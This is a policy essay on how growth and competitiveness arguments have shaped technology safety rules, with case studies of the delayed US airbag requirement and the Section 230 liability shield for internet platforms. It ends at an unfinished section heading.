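# How growth and competitiveness arguments have shaped technology safety rules

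## What the growth argument claims and how it reaches a safety rule

A safety rule is a binding requirement meant to prevent harm from a technology. It may require a firm to get approval before selling a product, meet a design standard, admit inspectors, report accidents, or pay for the damage it causes. Governments have often postponed, softened or dropped such rules after hearing the growth argument, that the rules would reduce growth, jobs, investment or innovation. This becomes the competitiveness argument when the speaker names a rival country or industry that would gain from the rule.

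Officials have heard growth and competitiveness arguments over cars, nuclear power, genetically engineered crops, internet platforms and financial services. They now hear them over advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The next month OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The legal scholar Abiri (2025) quotes both remarks in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, but opposes the arguments behind them and thinks the competitiveness argument fails even on its own ground of national security.

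### Five claims inside the argument

The growth argument contains five claims, though people usually present it as a single warning. Any one of the claims can be true while the others are false. Four appear within a few pages of the UK Government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026), where ministers made the case for a Regulating for Growth Bill.

The simplest claim is that the rule is expensive. Kingman and Vadera (2026) make this claim in *Taming Leviathan*, where they separate the cost of doing what a rule requires (policy costs) from the cost of proving that it was done (administrative costs). They cite survey figures in which the smallest firms spend about eighteen times as much time per employee on compliance as medium-sized ones. They also argue that departments are likely to write too many rules because they do not pay for them out of their own budgets.

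That is a good case for counting costs, but the claim leaves out the benefits, so it does not settle whether a particular rule is worth having. *Regulating for growth* (2026), a review by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, describes a 2021 reform of home energy standards that officials expected to cost business £4 billion over ten years and to bring society £4.5 billion over seventy. The costs fell early on firms that could complain, while the benefits came later and were spread across everybody.

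Both figures were forecasts. Researchers have compared the predicted costs of many rules, estimated before the rules took effect, with the realised costs found afterwards. Forecast savings from removing rules need the same check. In late 2025 the White House announced $211.8 billion in savings from deregulation. *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026), from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, traces 61 per cent of that figure to the Treasury, whose 118 actions included no rulemaking. Many of those actions were notices that old tax guidance was obsolete.

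The growth argument also claims that firms and investment will leave. The UK government reported that nearly a third of the leaders of British AI start-ups were considering a move abroad because of "regulatory complexity and capital constraints". That figure combines two causes, and only regulatory complexity is a matter for the regulator. It is also much easier to consider a move than to make one. Testing the claim would require finding out where firms went and whether they found looser rules there or just more money. Abiri holds that clear rules attract investment, which is equally testable.

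The competitiveness argument adds that a rival will win. For this to justify dropping a rule, Abiri points out, the rule must slow the firms it binds, the lead they gain without it must last, and that lead must make the country safer on balance. Abiri doubts all three, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. If leads vanish that fast, a few months of extra speed gain little. A defender can answer that in a close race a few months decide who is ahead at the decisive moment. The dispute therefore depends on whether such a moment exists, which figures on the size of the gap cannot settle.

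The claim that a rule delays benefits has the most moral weight. In the year before May 2026, British hospitals took more than four weeks to report on nearly 750,000 patients' scans, and the UK government cites evidence that each four-week delay in starting cancer treatment raises the risk of death by about ten per cent. If AI can read scans reliably, slow approval also harms patients, though nobody can identify which ones. But the government attributes the backlog to demand growing faster than the number of radiologists, so the approval rule did not cause it. At most the rule delays one remedy, and how much that matters depends on whether the product works, which approval is meant to establish.

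The last claim is that it is too early to know what to regulate. This claim is about knowledge rather than cost, and it can be sincere. In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people cannot foresee a technology's harms while it is young, and that by the time they can, it is hard to change. The difficulty of foreseeing harms supports waiting, but the difficulty of changing the technology later counts against it. Unlike the other claims, this one should weaken with time, so it is fair to ask those who make it what they would need to learn, and by when.

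### How governments make and undo safety rules

In the United States, Congress passes a statute that gives an agency power over some field, and the agency writes the detailed rules. Most federal law now comes from agencies. *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,441 agency rules in 2025 and 68 acts of Congress.

The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) describes how federal agencies make rules. An agency may start in response to an order from Congress, new data, or an accident. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that puts a neglected risk on the political agenda. The agency publishes a proposed rule with its reasons and legal authority, then takes public comments, usually for 30 to 60 days. In the final rule, it must answer the major criticisms and explain why it rejected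 the alternatives.

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a small White House office, reviews significant rules before an agency proposes them and again before it issues them. It checks the agency's estimate of costs and benefits, and the growth argument officially enters rulemaking through this review. The Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024) describes the estimate as one of several inputs to the decision, along with the statute and the president's priorities.

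An agency normally repeals a rule by repeating the steps it took to make it, but there are quicker ways. Congress can void a new rule by a resolution that the president signs, and the agency may not then reissue it in the same form. A court can strike a rule down, and since 2024 judges no longer defer to an agency's own reading of an unclear statute. Early results from Dobkin and colleagues suggest that the government now wins about half of such disputes, down from about 70 per cent. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove ten rules for each new one, extended White House review to agencies that Congress had made independent, and told agencies they could repeal certain rules without asking for public comments.

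Two other instruments differ mainly in timing. Approval before sale, which governs medicines in all three jurisdictions, requires the maker to satisfy a regulator that the product is safe before anyone can buy it. Under liability, the product goes on sale first and people it harms can sue, so the prospect of damages gives the maker a reason to take care. The EU has just widened liability. Makers answer for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and new rules that apply from 9 December 2026 cover software and AI, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy (2026).

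American injury suits mostly rest on state law, which federal law can displace through preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute, or courts can infer preemption from a statute's structure and purpose. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) gives an example from car safety, *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), in which the Supreme Court held that federal rules blocked certain state injury claims even though the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover them. Supporters of preemption want one national standard written by experts, while opponents want states to be free to experiment and juries to be able to fill the gaps that regulators leave. The effect on safety depends largely on what Congress puts in place of the state law it removes, which can range from a strong federal rule to nothing.

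Britain's process has fewer steps. Parliament passes an Act, and ministers then make detailed law under it. According to the Hansard Society, a research body that studies Parliament, this delegated legislation makes up most of the UK's general public law, and courts can review it. In the EU, the Commission, the bloc's executive, drafts a law and publishes an assessment of its likely effects. The Commission says a Regulatory Scrutiny Board examines this assessment. The elected Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, then negotiate and adopt the text. An EU regulation binds everyone directly. A directive sets a goal that each country must write into its own law, so the same argument can arise again in each country.

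### Five routes from argument to decision

Whoever wants to stop or weaken a rule can aim at any point in this machinery. Five routes recur.

- Postponement: the government keeps the rule but moves the date on which firms must comply, sometimes again and again.
- Liability shield: the legislature frees a class of firms from lawsuits over certain harms, or caps what they must pay.
- Reliance on existing law: the government holds that its old statutes are enough, often on the principle of product-based regulation, which judges a new product by its own properties and not by the technique that made it.
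- Trial exemption: the regulator lets chosen firms test a product on real customers for a limited time, under relaxed rules and supervision, in a scheme called a regulatory sandbox.
- A duty on the regulator to promote: the law gives one agency a dual mandate, so that it must both promote an industry and police its safety.

A postponement or a sandbox officially has an end date, so somebody has to decide again, while a shield or a finding that old law is enough lasts until the legislature has the time and votes to change it. Governments also combine these routes. The UK bill of 2026 would create sandbox powers across the whole economy, strengthen the existing duty on regulators to consider growth, and let ministers quickly turn a successful trial into permanent law. Ministers say that the bill "is not about deregulation" and that regulators must still put their core duties first.

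### Telling whether the argument changed the outcome

A minister who drops a rule soon after industry complains may have acted on the complaint or may have planned to drop the rule anyway. The best evidence of the motive is a recorded reason. Statutes often state their purposes, and American agencies must publish their reasoning, but officials choose these public justifications partly because they sound respectable and will hold up in court. Private records, such as internal papers disclosed in lawsuits or the White House tape of a 1971 meeting on car safety, are stronger evidence.

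The order of events is only limited evidence that a growth argument influenced a safety rule. In August 2024 eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, about SB 1047, a bill to impose documentation and review duties on the largest AI developers. They were worried about "the innovation economy of California". Newsom later vetoed the bill. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of the AI industry, attributes the veto to immense pressure. The sequence fits that explanation, but it would fit equally well if the letter had no effect on his decision. The timing would be stronger evidence if an official had committed to a rule, heard the argument and then reversed course with nothing else having changed in between.

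Four other explanations compete with the growth argument in nearly every case. Lobbying money is the hardest to separate from it, because lobbyists are paid to make the growth argument. Established firms also sometimes defend costly rules that keep new competitors out, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center notes. Whether officials checked the numbers that industry gave them is one useful sign of which explanation applies.

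Ideology is another possible explanation for changes to safety rules. In 2025 the US president titled his ten-for-one order "Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation". Yet *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026) describes a policy of repealing rules that no statute requires, regardless of their costs and benefits. If a government invokes prosperity but ignores costs and benefits, the growth argument is probably not the reason for the repeals.

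Officials who really do not know enough to act tend to say what they are waiting for, collect data and set a date to look again. The remaining possibility is that a regulator sensibly delayed a standard because the device it called for did not yet work. One can check this by finding out whether independent engineers agreed, or whether another firm was already selling such a device.

Even good evidence of this kind is limited by how the cases were found. Car safety, internet liability, genetic engineering and the other cases are included because the growth argument is on record in them. They can show how the argument works once it reaches a decision, but not how often it succeeds, because nobody has gone through the thousands of rules that agencies issue each year and counted those where it was made and failed.

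The growth argument sometimes fails. Late in the negotiations on the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued that strict duties on the makers of large general-purpose models would damage Europe's ability to compete, and proposed codes of conduct instead. Two leading start-ups, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, had reportedly lobbied the French and German governments hard. The duties went into the law anyway, as the AI Now Institute recounts. Unrecorded cases are harder to count, such as when an agency doesn't propose a rule because it knows what the response would be. Even when regulators have a written instruction to consider growth, its effects can be hard to trace. British regulators have had one since 2017, but the National Audit Office could not establish whether it had affected growth because the responsible departments lacked the data.

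## Postponing a rule: car airbags

The White House tape of 1971 concerns Standard 208, the American rule on protecting car occupants in a crash. Congress had ordered federal safety standards for cars in 1966, after a Senate committee concluded that voluntary ones had largely failed. Standard 208 at first required only seatbelts, and too few people wore them. So in 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed to require "passive restraints", devices that protect people without their having to do anything. The two kinds were the automatic seatbelt, which hangs from the door and wraps around the occupant as the door closes, and the airbag, a cushion that inflates when sensors detect a crash.

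Every new car, van and light truck has had to carry front airbags since the 1999 model year, thirty years after that proposal. Justice White counted about 60 rulemaking notices by 1983 in the Supreme Court's opinion on the rule, *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). The table lists the main changes of date. Its last two entries draw on *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology* (Abeles, 2004), a study of how the industry responded.

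| When | Decision | Deadline for new cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 1971 | Department issues a passive restraint rule | Autumn 1973 |
| 1972 | Department moves the date | August 1975 |
| 1975 | Department moves the date again | August 1976 |
| December 1976 | Secretary Coleman suspends the requirement | None |
| 1977 | Secretary Adams restores it | Model year 1982 for large cars, 1984 for all |
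| April 1981 | Secretary Lewis's department delays the first stage | September 1982 for large cars |
| Late 1981 | Department repeals the requirement | None |
| 1984 | Secretary Dole issues a new version | September 1989 for all cars |
| 1991 | Congress requires airbags by statute | September 1997 for cars, September 1998 for light trucks |

### The Oval Office, April 1971

On the morning of 27 April 1971, Henry Ford II, head of the Ford Motor Company, and his deputy, Lee Iacocca, met for 35 minutes with President Nixon and his adviser John Ehrlichman. The car makers had until the following Monday to challenge the airbag rule in court. Historians have a transcript of the conversation because a court ordered archivists to make one in a later lawsuit against General Motors, according to the Nixon Library's *Automobile Safety and Air Bag Transcript*.

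Before either visitor had made a case, Nixon called his views "extremely pro-business" and said of consumer and environmental rules that "we are fighting, frankly, a delaying action in many instances". The American documentary series Frontline published the transcript as *the meeting*.

Ford then argued that the problem affected the whole economy, since car makers, their suppliers and their dealers made up about a sixth of gross national product. He expected federal requirements to add between $100 and $800 to the price of a car by 1975, before inflation. He said the price of the Pinto, his cheapest model at $1,919, would rise by about half in three years, mainly because of the safety rules. Later in the meeting he estimated the combined cost of safety and emissions rules at $430 a car. That is less than half of the increase he predicted for the Pinto, so on his own figures most of it came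 from something else. The transcript has many gaps, but nobody in it asks about the difference.

Iacocca supplied the competitiveness argument. Foreign cars had 15 per cent of the market and about 27 per cent in California, and the Japanese were already underselling the Pinto by about $100. Henry Ford II admitted that importers would have to meet the same rules. Iacocca replied that they would fit the equipment with labour at $1.50 an hour, while Ford Motor Company paid $7. A rule that adds work to every car does cost a high-wage producer more, but how much more depends on how many hours an airbag takes to make and fit, and neither man gave that figure.

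Some of his complaints had nothing to do with growth. Ford had already finished designing its 1973 cars, and the department insisted on changing every model at once, although a three-year phase-in would have been cheaper. He was right about that, and later versions of the rule had a phase-in.

On bumpers, Iacocca wanted more federal regulation. About thirty states had different bumper laws, which he blamed on the insurance lobby, and Ford could not build thirty different cars. By his own account, he pleaded with a federal agency to take over bumper rules. The Justice Department's *Brief For The United States As Amicus Curiae* explains that under the 1966 Act, a federal safety standard displaces any state standard on the same aspect of a car unless the two are identical. A single mild federal standard would have suited Ford much better than thirty state ones.

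Nixon ended by promising not to judge the airbag question until he had heard the other side. Three days later Ehrlichman telephoned John Volpe, the Secretary of Transportation, and told him that the president wanted the order suspended that day. According to Frontline's *Conversation with Sec. Volpe*, Ehrlichman explained that the executives had persuaded Nixon the rule was a bad idea, and that those in the industry "are basically our friends". Volpe objected that the department had already given the companies two more years, and that Ed Cole of General Motors had told him GM could meet a 1973 date if it had a choice of devices. He thought Nixon had not heard both sides, but he agreed to comply and suggested a 30-day postponement.

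The order to suspend the department's rule came within three days after Nixon heard the argument, so the argument clearly mattered. But it was not the only influence, because Nixon had declared his sympathies before Ford spoke, and Ehrlichman counted friendship among the controlling considerations.

### Ten years of new dates

After the telephone call, the department kept the rule but postponed it, settling in 1972 on August 1975. Until then, car makers could instead install ordinary belts wired to an "ignition interlock", which stopped the engine from starting until the occupants had buckled up. Ford had petitioned for such a device in 1970, according to Abeles, and most companies chose it. Drivers hated it, and many disconnected the wires. In 1974 Congress banned any standard that relied on the interlock and gave itself a veto over future standards that required more than seatbelts.

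The industry had long said that the public would resent safety equipment it had not asked for, and the public did resent the interlock. That episode influenced every later decision. In 1976 Secretary William Coleman found passive restraints technologically and economically feasible, which amounted to rejecting the growth argument, but he suspended the requirement because he expected widespread public resistance. He proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars to win people over. His successor, Brock Adams, took office within weeks, thought the trial unnecessary and brought the rule back.

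General Motors had meanwhile offered airbags as an option on some large cars in the model years 1974 to 1976. It tooled up to make more than 100,000 and sold a little over 10,000. The low sales may not reflect a lack of demand, since the option cost between $225 and $315 and Abeles notes that GM never put its full marketing effort behind it.

By 1981 the American car industry was in serious trouble. In February the new Secretary, Andrew Lewis, reopened the rule because of changed economic circumstances and, in White's summary, "the difficulties of the automobile industry". Two months later the department gave makers of large cars another year, and later that year it repealed the requirement.

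By then officials were giving a different reason. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the part of the department that writes car standards, said it could no longer predict that the rule would save many lives. In 1977 it had assumed that 60 per cent of new cars would have airbags and 40 per cent automatic belts. Now the companies planned automatic belts for about 99 per cent, and most of these belts had a latch that let the owner unhook them permanently. The agency did not think it reasonable to spend about $1 billion on carrying out the rule under those conditions.

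White recounts the latch's history in a footnote. Regulators at first accepted only automatic belts that could not be detached. In April 1974 they agreed to a manufacturer's suggestion of an ordinary latch, provided it came with an interlock and a buzzer. When Congress banned those devices later that year, the agency dropped the condition but kept the latch. Seven years later, it abolished the rule, mainly on the ground that the belts could be detached.

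### What an agency must show to withdraw a rule

State Farm, a large car insurer, and the National Association of Independent Insurers challenged the repeal in court. They had the money to sue and a direct interest in fewer injuries. The car makers' association argued that judges should review the repeal of a rule as leniently as an agency's refusal to make one.

The Supreme Court disagreed. White reasoned that repealing a rule differs from declining to make one, because the agency is reversing its own earlier judgement about how best to carry out the law. It must look at the relevant evidence and give reasons that connect that evidence to its choice. It may not ignore an important part of the problem or offer an explanation that the evidence contradicts, and its lawyers cannot supply better reasons afterwards.

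The repeal failed this test. If detachable belts were useless, the obvious remedy was to stop accepting them and require airbags, which the agency still called effective. Its statement on the repeal did not discuss that option, and all nine justices held that the agency had to consider it.

The justices split five to four over the automatic belts. For the rule to pay for itself, belt use had to rise by 13 percentage points, and the agency said it could not count on even five. Surveys of Volkswagen Rabbits had found 34 per cent of drivers wearing manual belts and 84 per cent wearing automatic ones, but the agency discounted them because those cars had interlocks and their buyers were not typical. The majority accepted that but thought officials had overlooked inertia, since a forgetful driver leaves a manual belt off but an automatic one on. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the other four, found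 the agency's explanation adequate and added that a change of president was a perfectly reasonable basis for reassessing costs and benefits.

The Court said in its ruling that the agency could lawfully have suspended the rule, or moved its date, while it studied an airbag requirement. The agency needed full reasons only to abolish the rule. But a suspension can delay a rule by far longer than the suspension itself lasts, because companies stop preparing. Under the 1977 rule, the first cars would have had to comply in the autumn of 1981. In October 1982 the agency told the appeals court that, according to the manufacturers, they could not comply before September 1985.

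### How airbags arrived

In July 1984 Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a new rule, which phased in passive restraints from 10 per cent of cars in the 1987 model year to all cars in 1990. She declined to require airbags because of their cost and because she feared a repeat of the interlock revolt. Her department estimated that airbags would cost $320 a car, compared with $40 for automatic belts, and that replacing a deployed airbag would cost another $800. Instead, the rule counted a car with a driver's airbag as one and a half cars towards a company's quota. Dole also promised to cancel the rule if states with two-thirds of the population passed seatbelt laws by April 1989. Car makers campaigned for such laws, but the department never cancelled the rule.

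Dole's compromise later protected carmakers from injury claims, although they had fought the rule for fifteen years. Patricia Wood, who lost the use of her limbs in a 1981 crash, sued General Motors because her vehicle had no airbag. The Justice Department argued in 1990 that such lawsuits would push companies to fit airbags in every car and so defeat the variety of restraint systems that Dole wanted. The Supreme Court barred the lawsuits in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000).

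By then the market had moved toward airbags. Drivers disliked automatic belts nearly as much as they had the interlock, and the share of buyers who ranked safety first rose from under a tenth in the 1980s to about a third in the 1990s. Mercedes-Benz built its advertising around the airbag, and Chrysler made it standard equipment. Detroit's three big carmakers sold a little over 400,000 cars with airbags in 1989 and nearly two million in 1990. Abeles thinks the airbag's spread was almost a foregone conclusion by the time Congress wrote it into a transport spending act in December 1991. Still, the companies had been choosing between airbags and automatic belts because the 1984 rule required them to fit one or the other. In Britain, which had no such rule, BMW was still selling the airbag as a £745 extra in 1992.

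### What the delay cost in lives

In July 1980 the agency estimated that automatic protection would save 9,000 lives a year once all cars had it. A rule for new cars takes many years to reach that level, because old cars stay on the road. Postponing the rule delays the whole increase, so roughly 9,000 lives are eventually lost for each year of delay. Under the 1977 timetable, every new car would have had protection by model year 1984. That happened in model year 1990, six years later, which implies about 54,000 lives lost. Measured from the 1972 timetable, the delay was fourteen years, which gives about 126,000.

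Drawing on federal estimates, the crash researcher Mueller reports in *Airbags* that front airbags saved 4,330 lives in 2019, two decades after they became compulsory, and 70,059 in all up to then. At the 2019 rate, airbags would have saved about 26,000 lives over six years of delay and about 61,000 over fourteen. Both totals are too high, because fewer cars would have had airbags in the first years of a rule than had them in 2019.

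One reason for the gap is that the 1980 estimate covered automatic belts as well as airbags. Another is that people started wearing seatbelts. Of 100 people who would die in frontal crashes with no protection, an airbag alone saves 34, a belt alone saves 50, and the two together save 61, so the airbag saves only 11 more among people who buckle up. Thompson, Segui‐Gomez and Graham (2002), in *Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates*, checked the forecasts behind Dole's rule against real crashes. They found that officials had underestimated belt use and overestimated both how effective airbags would be and how many people would die without them. Thompson and colleagues still judged airbags a reasonable investment.

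The lower totals may be too low for the 1980s, when fewer people wore belts and each airbag would have done more good. They may also be far too high, because the companies planned to use detachable belts, and the 1977 rule would have saved few people if owners had unhooked them. A loss of tens of thousands of lives is credible only if the agency would have insisted on airbags or on belts that stayed fastened, the options it failed to examine in 1981.

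Car makers were also right to worry that airbags might injure people in moderate collisions. Mueller reports that airbags inflating in low-speed crashes killed more than 290 people between 1990 and 2008. Most of the dead were passengers, and more than 90% of those passengers were children and infants, usually unbelted or in rear-facing seats close to the airbag. Short and elderly drivers were also at risk. Regulators changed the rules to encourage gentler airbags from the 1998 models, and later required sensors that detect small occupants. NHTSA confirmed one death of this kind in 2008.

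This doesn't make the postponements wise, since nobody postponed the rule to study the risk to children, and airbags have saved more than two hundred lives for every death they caused. Coleman's trial might not have caught the problem either. About 138 million vehicles had airbags by 2003, and there had been roughly two airbag deaths per million vehicles. Even allowing for the greater danger of early designs, a trial of 500,000 cars might have produced one or two deaths.

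### What airbags cost per car

Iacocca told Nixon that safety equipment up to and including the airbag would add another $250 to each car, and complained that officials put the figure at $50. Estimates stayed that far apart for a decade. The figures below come from Abeles and are in 2002 dollars. Engineers worked out the realised costs by taking finished systems apart and pricing the pieces.

| Estimate | Cars per year | Cost to the buyer |
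| --- | --- | --- |
| Ford forecast, 1982 | 200,000 | $1,476 |
| Ford forecast, 1982 | Nearly all its cars | $419 |
| GM forecast, 1982 | 400,000 | $1,036 |
| GM forecast, 1982 | Nearly all its cars | $344 |
| Realised, Ford Tempo, 1988, driver's bag only | 25,000 | $1,233 |
| Realised, Ford Tempo, 1988, driver's bag only | 350,000 | $390 |
| Realised, Ford Taurus, 2000, both bags | 250,000 | $389 |

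So the companies knew fairly well what an airbag would cost in mass production. The alarming estimates assumed low production volumes, which was reasonable while carmakers could also meet the rule with automatic belts. Ford lost money on the few airbags it sold in the late 1980s, even at $815 each. But a rule requiring airbags would have created the high volumes needed to make them cheap. Abeles finds that the industry sometimes deliberately chose assumptions that inflated the cost, and that government and safety campaigners often guessed too low, although the agency's own forecasts came reasonably close.

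*Airbag Benefits, Airbag Costs* (2004) is more sceptical. It estimates that 250 million airbags cost $54 billion, or about $216 each, and argues that their effect on injuries was still uncertain. Later federal estimates, based on many more crashes, favour airbags. For all car safety standards together, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, estimate benefits of $17.3 trillion and costs of just over $1 trillion between 1968 and 2019.

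Ford's forecast for the Pinto looks less accurate in light of later evidence. Simons (2024), in *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS*, finds that half a century of safety standards accounted for about 9 per cent of the cost of a 2019 car, or $2,428. Abeles found that the airbag requirement had a negligible effect on sales across the industry. In the 1990 model year, American firms put airbags in a third of the cars they sold at home, while Japanese firms had them in 6 per cent. One explanation is that American firms saw airbags as a way to stand out from their Japanese rivals, who took two years to catch up.

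## Removing liability: internet platforms, with nuclear power as a comparison

Car makers gained protection from airbag lawsuits late and indirectly, when the Supreme Court inferred it from Dole's compromise. Congress gave internet companies liability protection in 1996, when their industry was only a few years old. With some exceptions, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops people from suing an online service over what its users post. Congress attached no safety duty to this protection and set no end date.

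### What an online service risked before 1996

American law had long distinguished publishers from distributors. A newspaper is liable for a defamatory statement it prints, just as the writer is, while a bookshop is liable only if it knew or had reason to know what it was selling. The Supreme Court gave the distributor rule a constitutional basis in 1959, reasoning that a bookseller who was liable for every book would tend to stock only those he had inspected.

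The dial-up services of the early 1990s, with their bulletin boards and chat rooms, did not fit well as either publishers or distributors. *What Was the Purpose of Section 230?* (Kosseff, 2023) describes two New York cases with opposite outcomes. In 1991 a federal judge treated CompuServe as a distributor because it had little editorial control over a newsletter on one of its forums. In May 1995, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a state judge treated Prodigy as a publisher. A user had posted a message on one of Prodigy's boards accusing an investment bank of fraud. Prodigy had rules of conduct and sometimes deleted posts that broke them, and the judge held that this choice opened it to greater liability than CompuServe.

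A service that removed some bad posts was therefore liable for all the ones it missed, while a service that removed nothing was fairly safe. Chris Cox, a Republican congressman, later told the Senate that he read about the ruling in a newspaper and immediately began drafting a bill (Cox 2020, *The PACT Act and Section 230*). A court eventually convicted the bank's founder, Jordan Belfort, of securities fraud, so the accusation Prodigy was sued over was essentially true.

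### What Congress enacted

Cox and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced their bill in June 1995 as an alternative to a Senate measure that made it a crime to post indecent material where children could see it. At the start of the resulting law, Congress found that online services had flourished "with a minimum of government regulation". It declared a policy to "preserve the vibrant and competitive free market" for them, "unfettered by Federal or State regulation", and to encourage tools that let parents filter what their children see. These passages contain the growth argument but not the competitiveness argument.

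The first protection is that nobody may treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A service loses this protection for material that it helps to create or develop, even in part. The second is that a service is not liable for removing, in good faith, material that it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". The law does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law, but it preempts conflicting state law.

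The legislative record on Section 230 is thin. Congress held no hearing on the bill. The House debate fills less than four pages, nobody spoke against it, and members voted 420 to 4 to add it to a large telecommunications bill. A committee of both chambers then dropped a ban on internet regulation by the Federal Communications Commission, without recording why, and added that "no cause of action may be brought" under conflicting state law. The committee's 214-page report covers Section 230 in three paragraphs. Kosseff doubts that most members knew about or understood the provision when they voted on the final bill.

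Cox told the House that he wanted to prevent another Prodigy ruling and that he did not want "a Federal Computer Commission with an army of bureaucrats". The Prodigy ruling is enough to explain the moderation shield, and it is the reason the committee's report emphasised. The growth argument better explains why the law did more than reverse one decision, and its policy statements gave judges a reason to read it broadly.

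### *Zeran* and the victim who complains

In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous user of America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts with slogans that mocked the victims. The advertisement told buyers to call Ken at a Seattle number, which belonged to Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. AOL took down the first advertisement after Zeran complained, but new ones appeared, and at the worst point he received an abusive call about every two minutes. He could not identify the author, so he sued AOL.

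In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court rejected Zeran's argument that AOL was at least a distributor and knew what it was distributing once he had complained. The judges reasoned that if a complaint could create liability, a service would have to make a quick legal judgement about every disputed post. It would delete the post, because deleting it carried no legal risk and keeping it might lead to a lawsuit. The court therefore barred any suit over a service's decision to publish, withdraw, postpone or alter what its users wrote.

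Kosseff notes that judges could have read the law more narrowly and held services liable for what they knew or had reason to know. But other courts quickly followed *Zeran*, and a House committee endorsed the broad reading in 2002. After that, a service that ignored a complaint was in the same legal position as one that acted on it. For example, a former boyfriend of Matthew Herrick used fake profiles on the dating app Grindr to send more than a thousand men to Herrick's home and workplace. Herrick complained repeatedly, but in 2019 the courts held that Section 230 barred most of his case.

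Three women sued Backpage, a site for classified advertisements, because traffickers had sold them through it when they were minors. They alleged that Backpage had designed its posting rules to help traffickers avoid detection. A federal appeals court dismissed the suit in 2016. Cox, who still defends the law, concedes in *Section 230* (Cox, 2022) that some courts have protected platforms that seem complicit in illegal behaviour, citing Backpage.

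Lawmakers could also make platforms' protection from liability conditional. Congress did so for copyright, which Section 230 does not cover, two years after passing that section. The EU then did the same for illegal content in general.

| Law | Claims the shield covers | What a host must do to keep it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 230 (US, 1996) | Most civil claims over users' content | Take no part in creating the content |
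| Digital Millennium Copyright Act (US, 1998) | Copyright | Remove material promptly after a valid notice, and cut off repeat infringers |
| e-Commerce Directive (EU, 2000) | Illegal content of every kind | Remove material promptly once it knows of it |

The EU directive also forbids governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything users post. The American copyright law lets a user contest a removal, and the host then restores the material unless the complainant sues. The judges in *Zeran* were partly right that liability after notice leads hosts to remove lawful material. A 2016 study by Urban, Karaganis and Schofield found that nearly 30 per cent of the automated copyright notices it examined were of questionable validity, and hosts rarely have much reason to contest such notices.

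### How much the shield contributed to growth

Supporters credit Section 230 with much of the modern internet. Cox told the Senate that without it millions of American websites could not carry users' content, and named Yelp, eBay, Wikipedia and Amazon among its beneficiaries. To show the internet's growth since 1995, he compared 20 million American adults online then with 7.5 billion people "today". The second figure was nearly the entire world population in 2020, and well above the number of internet users.

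Even accurate figures from before and after the liability shield cannot separate its effect from the effects of cheaper computers, faster connections and plentiful venture capital. Congress found that online services were already flourishing before it acted. Europe had a conditional shield and produced fewer large platforms, but it also had less venture capital and a market divided by language. In 2017 the Internet Association, a trade group, published a study it had commissioned from the consultancy NERA, which predicted that weaker liability protections would cost the United States 425,000 jobs and $44 billion a year. Congress has never weakened the protections enough to test this prediction.

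Copyright is a better comparison, because the same industry in the same country had weaker protection from liability. YouTube, which opened in 2005, depended on users' videos, many of which infringed copyright, and it became the largest video site in the world under a notice-and-takedown rule. Its smaller rival Veoh also followed the rule, but Universal Music sued it anyway. Veoh won in 2009 and filed for bankruptcy a few months later, blaming the cost and distraction of the litigation.

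Large platforms can grow under a conditional liability shield, at least if they have a rich parent company, as YouTube did in Google. The growth argument is stronger for services with many users and little money, which can go out of business even while winning in court. It is a weak reason to protect a service that did nothing about a specific, accurate complaint of serious harm.

### The defence and the criticism

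Defenders of Section 230 care most about the cost of getting a case dismissed. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, a collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, argue that the law works because it ends bad lawsuits as early as possible. They quote a judge's warning that websites would otherwise face "death by ten thousand duck-bites". If a lawsuit costs a site more than a post is worth to it, the site will delete the post even if it is lawful. Nobody can count the speech lost this way, but people writing about the powerful probably lose the most, because the powerful can best afford to threaten a suit.

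Kosseff also worries that competition could suffer if Congress made the liability shield depend on a duty of care, because regulators might write requirements that only the largest companies could meet.

The critics' argument starts with the victims. The legal scholar Danielle Citron, whose proposals Kosseff examines, would keep the moderation shield but narrow the other one, removing it from platforms that deliberately solicit or leave up stalking, harassment or intimate images. In such cases, other platforms would keep it only if they showed that they had taken reasonable steps, such as providing a way to report abuse. Her first version, in 2017, required reasonable steps in every case without specifying them. Kosseff thinks the later version is much less likely to stifle speech, but he is still not convinced that the law needs to change.

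After repeal, the constitutional rule for booksellers would remain, and courts would probably apply some form of it to websites, so they would not face the unlimited liability that Cox describes. The main drawback would be years of uncertainty while judges worked out how to apply the rule, and services that moderate might again be worse off than those that don't.

Both parties dislike the law, but for opposite reasons, so a bill that addressed one party's complaint would worsen the other's. Joe Biden called for repeal in 2020 because Facebook would not take down an advertisement with false claims about him, while the Trump administration complained that platforms removed too much content.

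### What narrowed the shield

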